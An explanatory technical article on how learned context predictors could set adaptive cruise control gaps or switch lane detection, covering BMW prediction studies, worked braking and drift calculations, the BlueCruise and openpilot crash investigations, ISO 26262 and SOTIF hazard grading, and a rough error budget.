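# Verifying learned context predictors in adaptive cruise control and lane detection

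## What a learned context predictor does in a car

A learned context predictor is a model, trained on recorded data, that infers the situation a car is in, or the setting its driver would choose there, and passes the result to a vehicle function. That function may be a minor comfort, such as automatic seat heating on cold mornings, or it may control the car's motion. Researchers have applied the same kind of model to adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. A similar model could select or disable the software that finds the lane in a camera image. A driver can correct a wrong guess about seat heating by pressing a button, but a wrong guess about the gap to a lorry at motorway speed can cause a crash, so engineers need evidence that the predictor is reliable before they let it act.

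### Context and the uses of a prediction

The field defines context broadly. *Context Discovery for Personalised Automotive Functions* (Segler, Kugele and Knoll, 2019) adopts A. K. Dey's definition of context as any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. This includes weather, road type, traffic, the presence of a passenger and the driver's habits.

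Segler and colleagues then distinguish the context the user perceives, C_U, from the context the vehicle's sensors measure, C_V. A passenger's mood is only in C_U, and a person whom only a night-vision camera can pick out is only in C_V. The driver acts on C_U but the model's input is C_V, so the model can learn the driver's choices only from the overlap of the two. If a driver asks for a longer gap whenever a nervous relative is in the car, more training data will not help the model predict this unless some measured signal correlates with the relative's presence.

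*Context-Aware Intelligent Vehicles* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the University of Michigan and General Motors, represents context as a state vector C(t), a list of numbers and labels that the car updates as it drives. The vector has six parts: map information such as road class and speed limits, nearby road users, environmental conditions, traffic rules, the state of the vehicle and its occupants, and data from roadside infrastructure. These parts differ in how quickly they change and how uncertain they are. Road class may stay the same for an hour, while the position of the car ahead is out of date within a fraction of a second. Any part of the vector can be the output of a learned model, so an error in one inferred entry reaches every function that reads the vector.

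A vehicle function can use a predicted context in three ways. The simplest is to set a parameter, such as the ACC's time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. The second is to switch a function on or off, or prompt the driver to do so. The third is to choose an algorithm. For example, the car can replace its ordinary lane detector with one suited to night or rain, or shut lane detection down when the markings are unreadable.

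Recommending a function is the mildest of these uses, because the driver still decides. In *Classification of Experience for Proactive In-Car Function Recommendations*, Micus, Homola and colleagues (2024) observed that drivers seldom use the assistance functions they have paid for. They built a classifier that uses the driving context to assign one of two labels to the experience a customer is likely to have with a function. They trained and evaluated it on 716,000 function activations from a manufacturer's customer fleet. They also measured how well a function performs on each section of road, so that the classifier could use this record as well as the state of the car. They judged the concept viable for recommending functions. A poor recommendation annoys the driver and may lead to a brief bad experience with the function, but it does not itself change any of the car's settings.

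### Adaptive cruise control, step by step

ACC uses a radar, usually together with a camera, to measure the distance and relative speed of objects ahead. The software then picks the lead vehicle, which is the nearest one in the car's own path. It estimates that path from the steering, the car's rate of turn and, when the camera detects them, the lane markings. Picking the lead vehicle is harder on a bend, because the vehicle straight ahead may be in the next lane.

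*Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes of ACC. With no lead vehicle in range, it holds the driver's set speed (cruise mode). Behind a slower vehicle, it adjusts speed to preserve the gap (following mode). Pressing the accelerator overrides the system while the pedal is held down, and pressing the brake turns the system off. Production systems handle the loss of a lead vehicle with particular care. According to *Smart Cruise Control display and control* in Kia's owner's manual, the car warns the driver with a message and a sound if the vehicle in front disappears while ACC is following it below a certain speed.

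In following mode a control law turns the measurements into an acceleration. A simple textbook form is

a = k₁(d − vT) + k₂(v_lead − v)

where a is the commanded acceleration, d the distance to the lead vehicle, v the car's own speed, v_lead the speed of the lead vehicle and T the time gap. The gains k₁ and k₂ are positive constants that the developer tunes. The product vT is the desired distance, so the first term speeds the car up when it is too far back and slows it when it is too close. The second term reacts to the difference in speed. When both cars travel at the same speed and d equals vT, the command is zero and the gap holds. Production controllers add limits on acceleration, a minimum distance at standstill and a lower layer that works the engine and brakes.

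A predicted time gap enters this law only as T. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and following at a steady 45 m has a time gap of 1.5 s. If a context predictor changes T to 1.0 s, the desired distance drops to 30 m and the first term jumps from zero to 15k₁. With an illustrative k₁ of 0.05 per second squared, the car begins to accelerate towards the vehicle ahead at 0.75 m/s². In general, the jump is k₁ times the speed times the change in T, so the same change in T has more effect at higher speeds. No term in the law depends on where T came from, so a predicted value has the same effect as an equal value the driver sets with a button.

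There are good reasons to let the time gap T depend on context. Liu and colleagues note that gaps under two seconds greatly raise collision risk, and that cruise systems can lengthen the gap at high speed or in poor visibility. A predictor that only lengthened the gap would be a modest addition to the car. But the models discussed below learn what a driver would choose, and drivers choose short gaps as well as long ones.

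Segler's dissertation, *Enabling Data-Driven Functions in Automotive E/E Architectures* (2021), contrasts two designs for a cruise control that learns. In one, the model outputs a single configuration value for a hand-written controller. This limits the model's influence to a few permitted values, and engineers can analyse the controller separately. In the other, the model outputs the acceleration itself from sensor data, with no hand-written control law between the model and the engine and brakes.

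Xu and colleagues' system for overtaking falls between the two designs. It groups a driver's past accelerations into three typical profiles. A classifier selects a profile using eleven numbers that describe the seconds before the manoeuvre, including speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and how unsteadily the driver has been steering. A neural network then adds a correction to the selected profile. The system learns from overrides, since each press of the accelerator with ACC on marks a moment when the car accelerated less than the driver wanted. The data are limited to one driver, who made three round trips on a French motorway in light traffic. The driver overrode ACC mostly when stuck close behind a slower vehicle and well below the desired speed. The researchers kept 140 of the 223 overtaking events for training, after removing those in which the driver had left the acceleration to the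 ACC.

### Lane detection, step by step

Lane detection starts from a camera image. A detector, today usually a neural network, marks the points in the image that belong to lane boundaries. Using the known height and angle of the camera, the software projects these points onto the road surface and obtains positions in metres. It fits a smooth curve through the points of each boundary and takes the curve midway between them as the centre of the lane. With x as the distance ahead of the car and y as the distance to its left, that centre line is approximately

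y(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x²

The offset c₀ is the distance from the car to the lane centre. The slope c₁ is close to the angle, in radians, between the car's heading and the lane, and 2c₂ is close to the curvature of the road. Lane keeping, the function that uses this output to steer, can compute a steering angle as a weighted sum of the three coefficients, so that the car turns left if the lane centre is to its left or the lane bears left. Small errors matter because a heading error of 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, moves a car travelling at 30 m/s sideways by 0.3 m every second.

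A context prediction acts either before the first of these steps or after the last. Before the first step, it determines which detector, or which detector thresholds, to use for the light and weather. After the last step, it switches lane keeping off, or keeps it from engaging, where markings are probably absent or misleading. The predictor does not alter the curve directly in either case.

Evidence for the choice of algorithm comes mainly from related work on perception. Liu and colleagues describe HydraFusion, a perception system that can combine data from several sensors early in the processing, late, or at both stages, and chooses among these methods according to weather, lighting and type of scene. They report more robust detection in adverse conditions without extra computation. A lane detector for night or rain would need the same mechanism, but this result is for sensor fusion and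 would have to be tested separately for lane detection.

Segler tested the decision to disable more directly by training models to predict, from a car's other signals, whether valid lane markings were present. He labelled the data using the car's lane-width measurement, which takes a special value when the camera finds no lane. On a scale where 0 is no better than always giving the same answer and 1 is perfect, the best average score over 82 data sets was 0.03. He had reduced the signals to one reading every ten seconds, which may be too coarse for markings that come and go within a few hundred metres. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that thousands of signals together contain enough information to make this prediction.

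### What the BMW studies measured

Before these experiments, *Context Prediction Architectures in Next Generation of Intelligent Cars* (Shafaei, Muller and colleagues, 2018) analysed what a car would need in order to predict context, using adaptive air conditioning and adaptive cruise control as examples. Shafaei and colleagues expected context prediction to improve comfort and vehicle dynamics, and to be a step towards automated driving. A year later, Segler and colleagues published quantitative results. Their study remains a useful reference point because it applied one method to comfort functions and to ACC settings in the same cars.

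Its purpose was to find out which of a car's signals describe a driver's behaviour. The researchers, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, used recordings from eight BMW 7 Series cars that customers drove in a field study. Each car produced about 12,000 signals, not counting raw camera or radar data. Sampling every 30 seconds gave between 5,652 and 28,773 samples per car, or roughly 47 to 240 hours of driving. The researchers used the first two thirds of each recording for training and the last third for testing.

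The researchers tried to predict seven settings. The switch between day and night display depends only on a brightness sensor, so it tests whether the method works. The other six depend on the driver: whether ACC is on, which of four gap settings it has, the driving mode (comfort, sport or eco), seat heating, the driver's window and the cabin temperature. For each setting, the researchers deleted the function's own output signals so that a model couldn't, for example, simply read the seat heater's status. They then used 17 selection algorithms to rank the remaining signals by how strongly they were associated with the setting. They fed the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 signals into a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between groups of examples. They did one run for each combination of setting, car and algorithm, which made 952 runs across seven settings, eight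 cars and 17 algorithms.

They scored the runs by balanced accuracy, which is the share of samples labelled correctly in each true state, such as "on" or "off", averaged over the states. A later seat-heating experiment in *Integration and Evaluation of Quantum Accelerators for Data-Driven User Functions* (Hubregtsen, Segler and colleagues, 2019) shows why this measure is useful. The heating was off in 1,830 of the 2,327 test samples, so a model that always answered "off" would have an ordinary accuracy of 79% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The classifier's 93.2% accuracy is therefore less impressive than it looks.

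The best selection algorithms reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.78 for whether ACC was on or off, which means that, averaged over the two states, the model mislabelled more than one sample in five. The best figure for the gap setting was 0.74. Balanced accuracy was 0.97 for the day and night display and 0.55 for seat heating, which is barely better than always giving the same answer.

If drivers had used all four gap settings, a constant answer would score 0.25. But the weakest selection algorithm, which scored exactly 0.50 on the on/off functions, scored 0.52 on the gap. This suggests that many drivers used only one or two settings during the test period. If so, 0.74 is a smaller improvement over a constant answer than it would be with all four settings in use. The published figures are also somewhat favourable to the method, because the researchers reported each algorithm's best result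 across the six signal counts and appear to have chosen it using the same held-out data.

Segler repeated the study on a larger scale for his dissertation, using 101 data sets, one per driver, 15 selection algorithms and the top 30 signals. He dropped every combination in which the driver had not used at least two states of the function in both the training and the test part, because a setting that never changes is trivial to predict. This left 680 of 2,424 combinations. He scored them by Matthews correlation, which compares predicted with true labels and is 0 for a constant answer and 1 for a perfect one. Besides the support vector machine, he trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the answers of many decision trees. The table shows the best averages from both studies, and for 2021 it gives the result of whichever classifier did better. The studies use different scales, so only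 the order of the functions can be compared across columns.

| Setting to predict | Best balanced accuracy, 8 cars (2019) | Same, using all signals | Best correlation, selected signals (2021) | Data sets used (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day or night display | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 69 |
| Driving mode | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 32 |
| ACC on or off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 58 |
| ACC gap setting | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 46 |
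| Driver's window | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 74 |
| Driver's seat heating | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Cabin temperature | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 49 |

Driving mode, which was predicted almost perfectly in 2019, drops from first place to third. A likely reason is that the earlier study counted all eight cars for every setting, including any whose driver never left comfort mode. The two ACC settings do not fall in the ranking. They stay well above chance in the larger sample, which is evidence that a car's signals contain information about how its driver uses cruise control.

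Both studies tested prediction, not safety. Neither sent predicted settings to a working cruise control or measured gaps, braking manoeuvres or near misses. The scoring penalises all errors equally, so predicting the shortest gap when the driver wanted the longest counts the same as missing by one step. The training and test samples come from the same drivers, so the results do not show how the model would behave with a new driver.

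The on/off result also has a subtler problem. The researchers removed the ACC's outputs, but its effects still show up elsewhere in the car. An accelerator pedal at rest while the car holds 120 km/h is strong evidence that ACC is already on. A model can score well by detecting this, but it would then be useless for deciding when to switch ACC on. A fairer test would score the model only on the moments just before the driver presses the button.

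Signal selection also matters for later verification. Segler and colleagues proposed selecting signals inside each customer's car, so that each driver's model would read its own set. They acknowledged that developers could then not fully know the inputs in advance and would need extra verification.

### From research to production

In October 2019 Hyundai Motor Group announced a cruise control of this kind, which uses machine learning to learn the driver's habits and, according to the company, drives in an identical pattern. Hyundai planned to fit it to future vehicles. GoAuto's *Hyundai brings AI to adaptive cruise control* (2019) reported that the front camera and radar record how far the driver stays behind the vehicle in front, how strongly the driver accelerates and how quickly the driver responds to changing conditions. This extends the parameter-setting use of a prediction from one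 setting to a small group.

Seven years later, personal ACC still looks more like a research subject than a standard feature. In September 2026, Xu and three colleagues wrote that manufacturers typically calibrate ACC for an average driver, and they used a production Renault's behaviour as the generic baseline to improve on. Two of the four list only an industrial affiliation. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), earlier work on personalised ACC generally judged a model by how closely it mimicked manual driving, without letting drivers try the result. Mimicry is convenient to measure because it needs only recordings, but it cannot show whether people want their car to drive as they do, or whether they should want that.

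### Assistance, automation and the meaning of proof

The consequences of a wrong prediction depend on whether a driver is supervising the system. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. ACC alone is Level 1, and ACC with continuous lane keeping is Level 2. Both levels count as driver assistance because the driver supervises and must be ready to correct the system at any moment. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it). At Level 3, a person must still take over on request. A Level 4 system must reach a safe state without help, and a Level 5 system is not restricted to a particular domain.

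A context predictor can be used at any level of driving automation, but its role changes with the level. In an assisted car, the driver can brake if the gap setting is poor, provided they notice. In an automated car, the same prediction may help determine whether the vehicle is still inside its operational design domain, for example whether the rain has become too heavy, and no attentive human is there to correct a mistake. Results from assisted driving therefore do not carry over to automated driving without further argument.

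A context predictor's reliability is how often its predictions are right in use, and how well its stated confidence matches that rate. If a model gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand predictions and about 900 are correct, its confidence is trustworthy, and a driving function can be designed to allow for the errors. If only 700 are correct, the function will rely on the predictions more than it should. The BMW figures estimate how often predictions are right for known drivers in one model of car, but they don't measure how well confidence matches accuracy.

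To verify a component, engineers gather evidence, by test or proof, that it meets its written specification. The specification for a gap predictor might require that it always output one of four permitted settings, never move more than one step at a time, and never shorten the gap in rain. Engineers can check each of these requirements. To validate the whole system, they gather evidence, mostly from road tests and simulation, on whether it is safe enough in the conditions where people will use it. A predictor can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification left something out.

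The specification for a learned predictor is always incomplete, because nobody can write down in advance the right gap for every driver in every situation. Developers train a model because they lack such a rule. They have a record of the driver's past choices instead, and a model that reproduces this record perfectly will also reproduce any habit the driver has of following too closely.

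## How a wrong prediction becomes a hazard

A gap predictor can put a car too close to the vehicle ahead by wrongly predicting the gap the driver wants, or by correctly predicting that the driver wants an unsafe one. The table shows the possible outcomes for a car at 30 m/s when the time gap can be either 2.2 s or 1.0 s.

| Driver wants | Model predicts | Accuracy score counts this as | Distance to the vehicle ahead |
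|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 2.2 s | right | 66 m |
| 2.2 s | 1.0 s | wrong | 30 m |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 s | right | 30 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.2 s | wrong | 66 m |

When the car picks a 1.0 s time gap, a cautious driver who prefers a longer gap ends up as close to the vehicle ahead as a tailgater who prefers 1.0 s. An accuracy score like those in the BMW studies counts only the cautious driver's setting as an error. If the model gave the tailgater a longer gap, the score would count that as an error too, although the longer gap is safer.

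Better data and models reduce mistakes about what drivers want, but they don't help when a driver wants something unsafe. Keeping a tailgater's car at a safe distance requires a rule that the driver's recorded habits cannot override, such as a minimum gap in rain.

A driver who chose a 1.0 s gap also has some idea of how closely the car will follow. If the driver wanted 2.2 s and the predictor shortened the gap, they may not notice, and so may be slower to step in.

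### A short gap and a hard stop

A short gap becomes dangerous when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. Suppose also that the ACC takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at no more than 3.5 m/s², an assumed limit that keeps ordinary braking comfortable.

The lead car stops in 30²/(2 × 8) = 56.3 m. The following car covers 15 m before its brakes act and another 30²/(2 × 3.5) = 128.6 m while braking. To stop behind the lead car it therefore needs a gap of

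15 + 128.6 − 56.3 ≈ 87 m

which is a time gap of 2.9 s. Both settings in the table are shorter than that, so even the correct prediction of 2.2 s ends in a collision unless something brakes harder than the ACC.

With the 66 m gap, the following car hits the stationary lead car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). With the 30 m gap, the cars collide 3.3 s after the lead car starts to brake. The lead car is then still moving at 3.5 m/s and the following car at about 20 m/s, so the closing speed is 17 m/s (60 km/h). Crash energy grows with the square of the closing speed, so the wrong prediction nearly doubles it.

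The wrong prediction also leaves the driver or an emergency system less time to prevent the crash. Suppose full braking slows the car at 9 m/s², a little less than a modern car can manage on a dry road, and takes effect at once. With the 66 m gap, full braking avoids the collision if it begins within 4.6 s after the lead car starts to brake, but with the 30 m gap it must begin within 1.75 s.

A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, cited in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), helps put the 1.75 s in context. Drivers who had glanced into the car for less than 1.1 s took an average of 1.5 s to respond to a hazard once they looked up. After glances longer than 1.6 s, they took 2 s and crashed more often. With a 30 m gap, an attentive driver could just respond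 in time, but a distracted one probably could not. With 66 m, both would have time to spare. The drivers in the study were controlling the car themselves, so people who are only supervising an ACC may well respond more slowly.

Automatic emergency braking can brake hard without the driver, but there is little evidence that it works at speeds like the 67 mph in the example. In 2022, when the cars in the NTSB's investigation were built, American consumer tests ran emergency braking against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and the European programme Euro NCAP went up to about 50 mph. A US rule that takes effect for most new vehicles in September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, the system will have to activate, but the rule doesn't specify how much it must reduce the car's speed.

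The NTSB cites an analysis of US crash data in which the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph, but below 1% at 39 mph. The closing speed of 17 m/s in the example is 37 mph, so if the ACC brakes as it should, a wrongly shortened gap will usually wreck cars without killing anyone in them. The danger is far greater if the ACC does not brake at all, or if the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle.

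### A small heading error

A lane error leaves even less time. A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If its heading is off by 1° at 30 m/s, it drifts sideways at 30 × sin 1° = 0.52 m/s and reaches the lane line in about 1.5 s.

Lane keeping will not necessarily correct the drift. If only the estimated slope c₁ were wrong, the car's growing offset from the lane centre would soon make the controller steer back. But suppose the detector mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking, and the seam diverges from the real lane by 1°. The software measures both the offset and the slope against the seam. Both values stay close to zero as the car follows the seam, so the controller does not steer back.

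A context predictor can cause this error by leaving the daytime detector in use on a wet road at night, where seams shine like paint. It can also report that valid markings are present when only the seam is visible to the camera. In both cases, a single wrong context label leads to the geometric error.

The gap error endangered people only when the car ahead braked hard, but steering along a false lane line is dangerous without any other event. Only an empty neighbouring lane, a separate warning system or a driver with hands close to the wheel prevents a crash.

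### The cautious error and its costs

In adaptive cruise control, a longer gap is usually the cautious error, so a developer can make the predictor choose the longer setting whenever it is unsure. Lane detection has no similar safe default, because placing the lane centre too far to either side moves the car in that direction, and there may be a lorry or a barrier on either side.

Switching lane keeping off as a precaution when the predictor has low confidence in the lane markings relies on the driver noticing. Ford's early research suggests that many drivers would not. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford ran a trial with a rival hands-free system from General Motors. Eighty per cent of the participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter believed that the car could still steer itself if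 it lost the lane markings. Ford says that it redesigned its displays and warnings in response, but the trial still shows that an unnecessary switch-off can be a hazard.

Long gaps can also cause problems. If a predictor changes the time gap from 1.0 s to 2.2 s at 30 m/s, the desired distance grows by 36 m. With the gain k₁ = 0.05 used earlier, the control law then commands a deceleration of 1.8 m/s², and the driver behind sees the car slow down for no visible reason. A controller can spread the change over more time, but the car still has to slow down to open the gap.

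A long gap also leaves room for other cars to move in. If one enters the lane 30 m ahead, the time gap drops back to 1.0 s, and the ACC has to brake again to restore 2.2 s. Current systems often handle such cut-ins badly. For its *Active Driving Assistance System ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring association AAA drove cars with driver assistance through heavy traffic for an average of 16.2 hours each. The most common problem, occurring about once every 24 minutes, was an inadequate response to a vehicle cutting in. The cars averaged about 21 mph, so this rate does not apply to motorway speeds, and it is not evidence that long gaps attract more cut-ins. But if a predictor does cause more cut-ins, it will add to a problem that these systems already have.

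A driver who finds the ACC too cautious may also override it or stop using it, and then loses whatever protection it offered. Developers face strong pressure to avoid needless braking, which can lead them to design a system that doesn't brake when it needs to.

### The BlueCruise and openpilot crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is such a design. It combines ACC with lane centring and lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on mapped motorways, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to the NTSB, Ford designed its ACC not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, gives the range as 62 mph and above. Ford's reason was that the sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind.

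In this design, "stationary" means that the sensors have never registered the object as moving. The exclusion would apply to a car that had already broken down in the lane, but not to the lead car in the worked example, because the ACC had been tracking it before it stopped.

The NTSB's March 2026 report covers two fatal crashes of this kind, both at night with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 12 seconds. He had been looking at the navigation screen, and he watched the road for about one of the last five seconds before the crash. The car had warned him about his inattention twice in the last half minute.

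Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E drove through a 45 mph work zone at about 72 mph. The car ahead swerved around two stationary vehicles, and the Ford hit them, killing their drivers. The Ford's combined radar and camera system registered the nearer vehicle 0.4 s before impact, but its confidence that the vehicle was a threat was too low to trigger emergency braking. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably also using a phone. Investigators found no record of the driver or the car braking or steering to avoid impact in either crash.

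The Philadelphia crash also shows that a car can be dangerous when it does what its driver wants. BlueCruise was holding a speed far above the limit, and a speed predictor trained on this driver might have treated 72 mph as correct. Ford offers a cruise control that adapts to the speed limit, but drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph more. The NTSB concluded that this feature was not in use, because even with that tolerance it would have held the car to 65 mph.

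That conclusion assumes that the car had read the 45 mph signs. Its map still listed the limit as 55 mph, which, with the same tolerance, would have allowed 75 mph. Ford gives priority to the camera when the two disagree, so the car should have used the lower limit. But a single wrong context value would have put the recorded speed within the range the system allowed.

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main element of the probable cause in both crashes. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers use hands-free mode in work zones with reduced speed limits, and recommended speed tolerances that account for traffic and road complexity. A car designed to follow this recommendation would depend more on recognising its context correctly.

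NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in 2024 and found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that involved no crash among Ford vehicles with BlueCruise or similar systems. Many owners said ACC unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so they had to brake hard or the emergency system activated.

In September 2026 the agency began a similar investigation of openpilot, open-source software that runs on a Comma.ai device and provides adaptive cruise control and lane centring in more than 325 car models. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the investigation opened on 21 September over concerns that cars did not detect, or did not respond to, stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports three deaths and 11 injuries.

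Investigators have not yet established which hardware and software was active in each of these five crashes. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* reports that the system was "powered on or engaged", so it may not have been controlling every car. Some of the cars may also have been running modified software. In a fatal crash in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota with a third-party version called FrogPilot hit an unoccupied police car standing in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles can affect its cruise control and that the system has limits in hard braking.

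Nobody has shown that a learned context predictor caused any of the BlueCruise or openpilot crashes. Ford's speed threshold is a fixed rule, and both investigations concern how the cars detect and respond to obstacles. But the accidents follow a pattern that also applies to context predictors, in which a function reaches a situation it cannot handle and the driver does not step in.

An NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns something closer to a missed context. The agency opened it in October 2024, after four crashes, to assess whether the system can detect reduced visibility on the road and respond appropriately, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis. A developer might use a context predictor to judge whether visibility is too poor for a function.

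### Grading the hazard under ISO 26262

Skores's *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* reports that Ford responded to the NTSB's findings by pointing out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The car industry has one safety standard for equipment that fails and another for equipment that works as designed but is still dangerous, and a context predictor needs both.

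ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions. Engineers first list possible malfunctions, for example "the ACC keeps a shorter gap than it should". They combine each malfunction with a driving situation, such as following a car on a motorway, and grade the result on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the grades as follows.

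| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | no injuries | light or moderate injuries | severe injuries, survival probable | life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | – |
| Exposure (E) | – | very low probability | low | medium | high |
| Controllability (C) | controllable in general | simple to control | normally controllable | difficult or impossible to control | – |

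The three grades together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how strict development must be. The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding the grades gives the same result if none of them is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM, for "quality management", meaning the hazard places no ASIL requirements on the component.

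For example, an analyst might rate the short gap S3 because the vehicle ahead could be a motorcycle, E3 for the chance of meeting a hard stop, and C2 because most drivers would brake in time. The sum is 8, which gives ASIL B. An analyst who used the injury figures for cars could argue for S2 and ASIL A. In an automated car with nobody supervising, the controllability rating would rise to C3 and the hazard to ASIL C. Steering out of the lane at motorway speed could be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D, and Abbaspour and colleagues list certain self-steering failures at that level. A wrongly heated seat that injures nobody is S0 and needs no ASIL.

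None of the three scales measures how often the predictor is wrong. Exposure measures how often the car is in the relevant situation, regardless of what the model does. A gap predictor that errs one time in four gets the same ASIL as one that errs one time in a million if both serve the same function. The ASIL determines how much care developers must take, but they have to derive the accuracy they need in some other way.

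### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures, such as a damaged memory cell, and systematic faults, such as a programming mistake. Suppose a predictor shortens the gap to the car ahead in sleet because its training data contained no sleet. Engineers would find no fault to repair, because the hardware works and the software computes what its developers built it to compute.

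ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It applies when a function's design or sensing is insufficient for a situation, or when people misuse the function in a foreseeable way. The sleet in the example is a triggering condition, a condition that turns a hidden weakness into dangerous behaviour. The standard's description also fits BlueCruise, because its ACC worked as Ford designed it and driver inattention is foreseeable misuse. Ford's reply and the NTSB's criticism can therefore both be correct.

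The SOTIF procedure uses the same scales, but according to Abbaspour and colleagues, a hazard needs further analysis whenever both its severity and its controllability are above zero, however rare the situation is. Engineers then estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. One common criterion is that the new function must be at least as safe as the system or the competent human driver it replaces. Another is that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. The engineers use the overall criterion to derive measurable targets for each class of situation, such as following another car in heavy rain.

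Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm apply both standards to a component that closely resembles a context predictor. It uses camera and other sensor data to estimate whether a car is inside the operational design domain of a hands-off driving function. If it wrongly places the car inside that domain, drivers may take their hands off the wheel where they still need to steer. The researchers rated this error QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible at Level 2. In their SOTIF analysis they rated it S2 and C2, and those ratings require an assessment of the remaining risk.

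The example is useful but theoretical. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, and they do not measure how often the component errs. In their version of the ASIL table, S2 and C2 lead to QM only if exposure is low or very low. If drivers often encountered roads on which the component could go wrong, the error would be at least ASIL A. Still, the example's central point, that a QM grade does not prove a component's mistakes are harmless, holds for learned predictors generally.

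SOTIF also covers cases where the model correctly predicts what the driver wants, but what the driver wants is unsafe. The weakness is then in the specification, which required the model to reproduce the driver's choices but did not address whether those choices were safe.

### An error budget

An error budget connects the model's accuracy with the risk on the road. For the gap predictor, a simple version is

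hazard rate = rate of demanding events × chance of an unsafe error at that moment × chance that nothing catches it

A demanding event is one in which the gap matters, such as a hard stop by the car ahead. Suppose that one occurs every 100 hours of driving, that the predictor has wrongly shortened the gap in one case out of ten, and that the driver and the emergency brake together fail in one case out of a hundred. The hazard rate is then

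0.01 per hour × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per hour

or one uncaught error in 100,000 hours, a figure that would take about 300,000 crash-free hours to support by road testing alone.

At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each using ACC for 300 hours a year, would have about 300 such crashes annually. For a rough comparison, Ford reported nine crashes with BlueCruise in hands-free mode and more than half a billion miles of use, according to Jacobs. At an average of 65 mph, that is about one reported crash in 850,000 hours. The mileage is Ford's own, and the NTSB considers the federal crash data incomplete, so the true rate may be higher. Still, a budget that allows one crash in 100,000 hours from gap errors alone looks too generous.

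The first number depends heavily on what counts as a demanding event. In heavy traffic, AAA recorded about 2.5 cut-ins an hour that the car handled badly, which is 250 times the rate assumed above. That figure already combines the demanding event with the error, so multiplying it by a separate chance of error would count the error twice.

Evidence for the last number is weaker still. The 32 crashes make up 1.6% of all reports on the Ford vehicles that NHTSA examined, which seems close to the assumed one in a hundred, but owners decide which near misses to report, and the reports cover many kinds of incident. The assumed number also depends on which protections are switched on. The cars in the two fatal crashes ran BlueCruise 1.0, which drivers could use with emergency braking disabled, although neither driver had disabled it. According to ArcaMax, BlueCruise has worked only with emergency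 braking enabled since version 1.4.

Multiplying the three averages is valid only if they are independent, and here they may not be. Heavy rain at night can make hard stops more common, give the predictor inputs that were rare in its training data, and make the danger harder for both the emergency braking system and the driver to detect. Suppose one hour in ten is like this, and in those hours each of the three numbers is five times its overall average. The overall averages remain 0.01 per hour, 0.1 and 0.01, but the hazard rate rises to about 0.00013 per hour, almost 13 times the original result, with nearly all of the risk coming from those hours.

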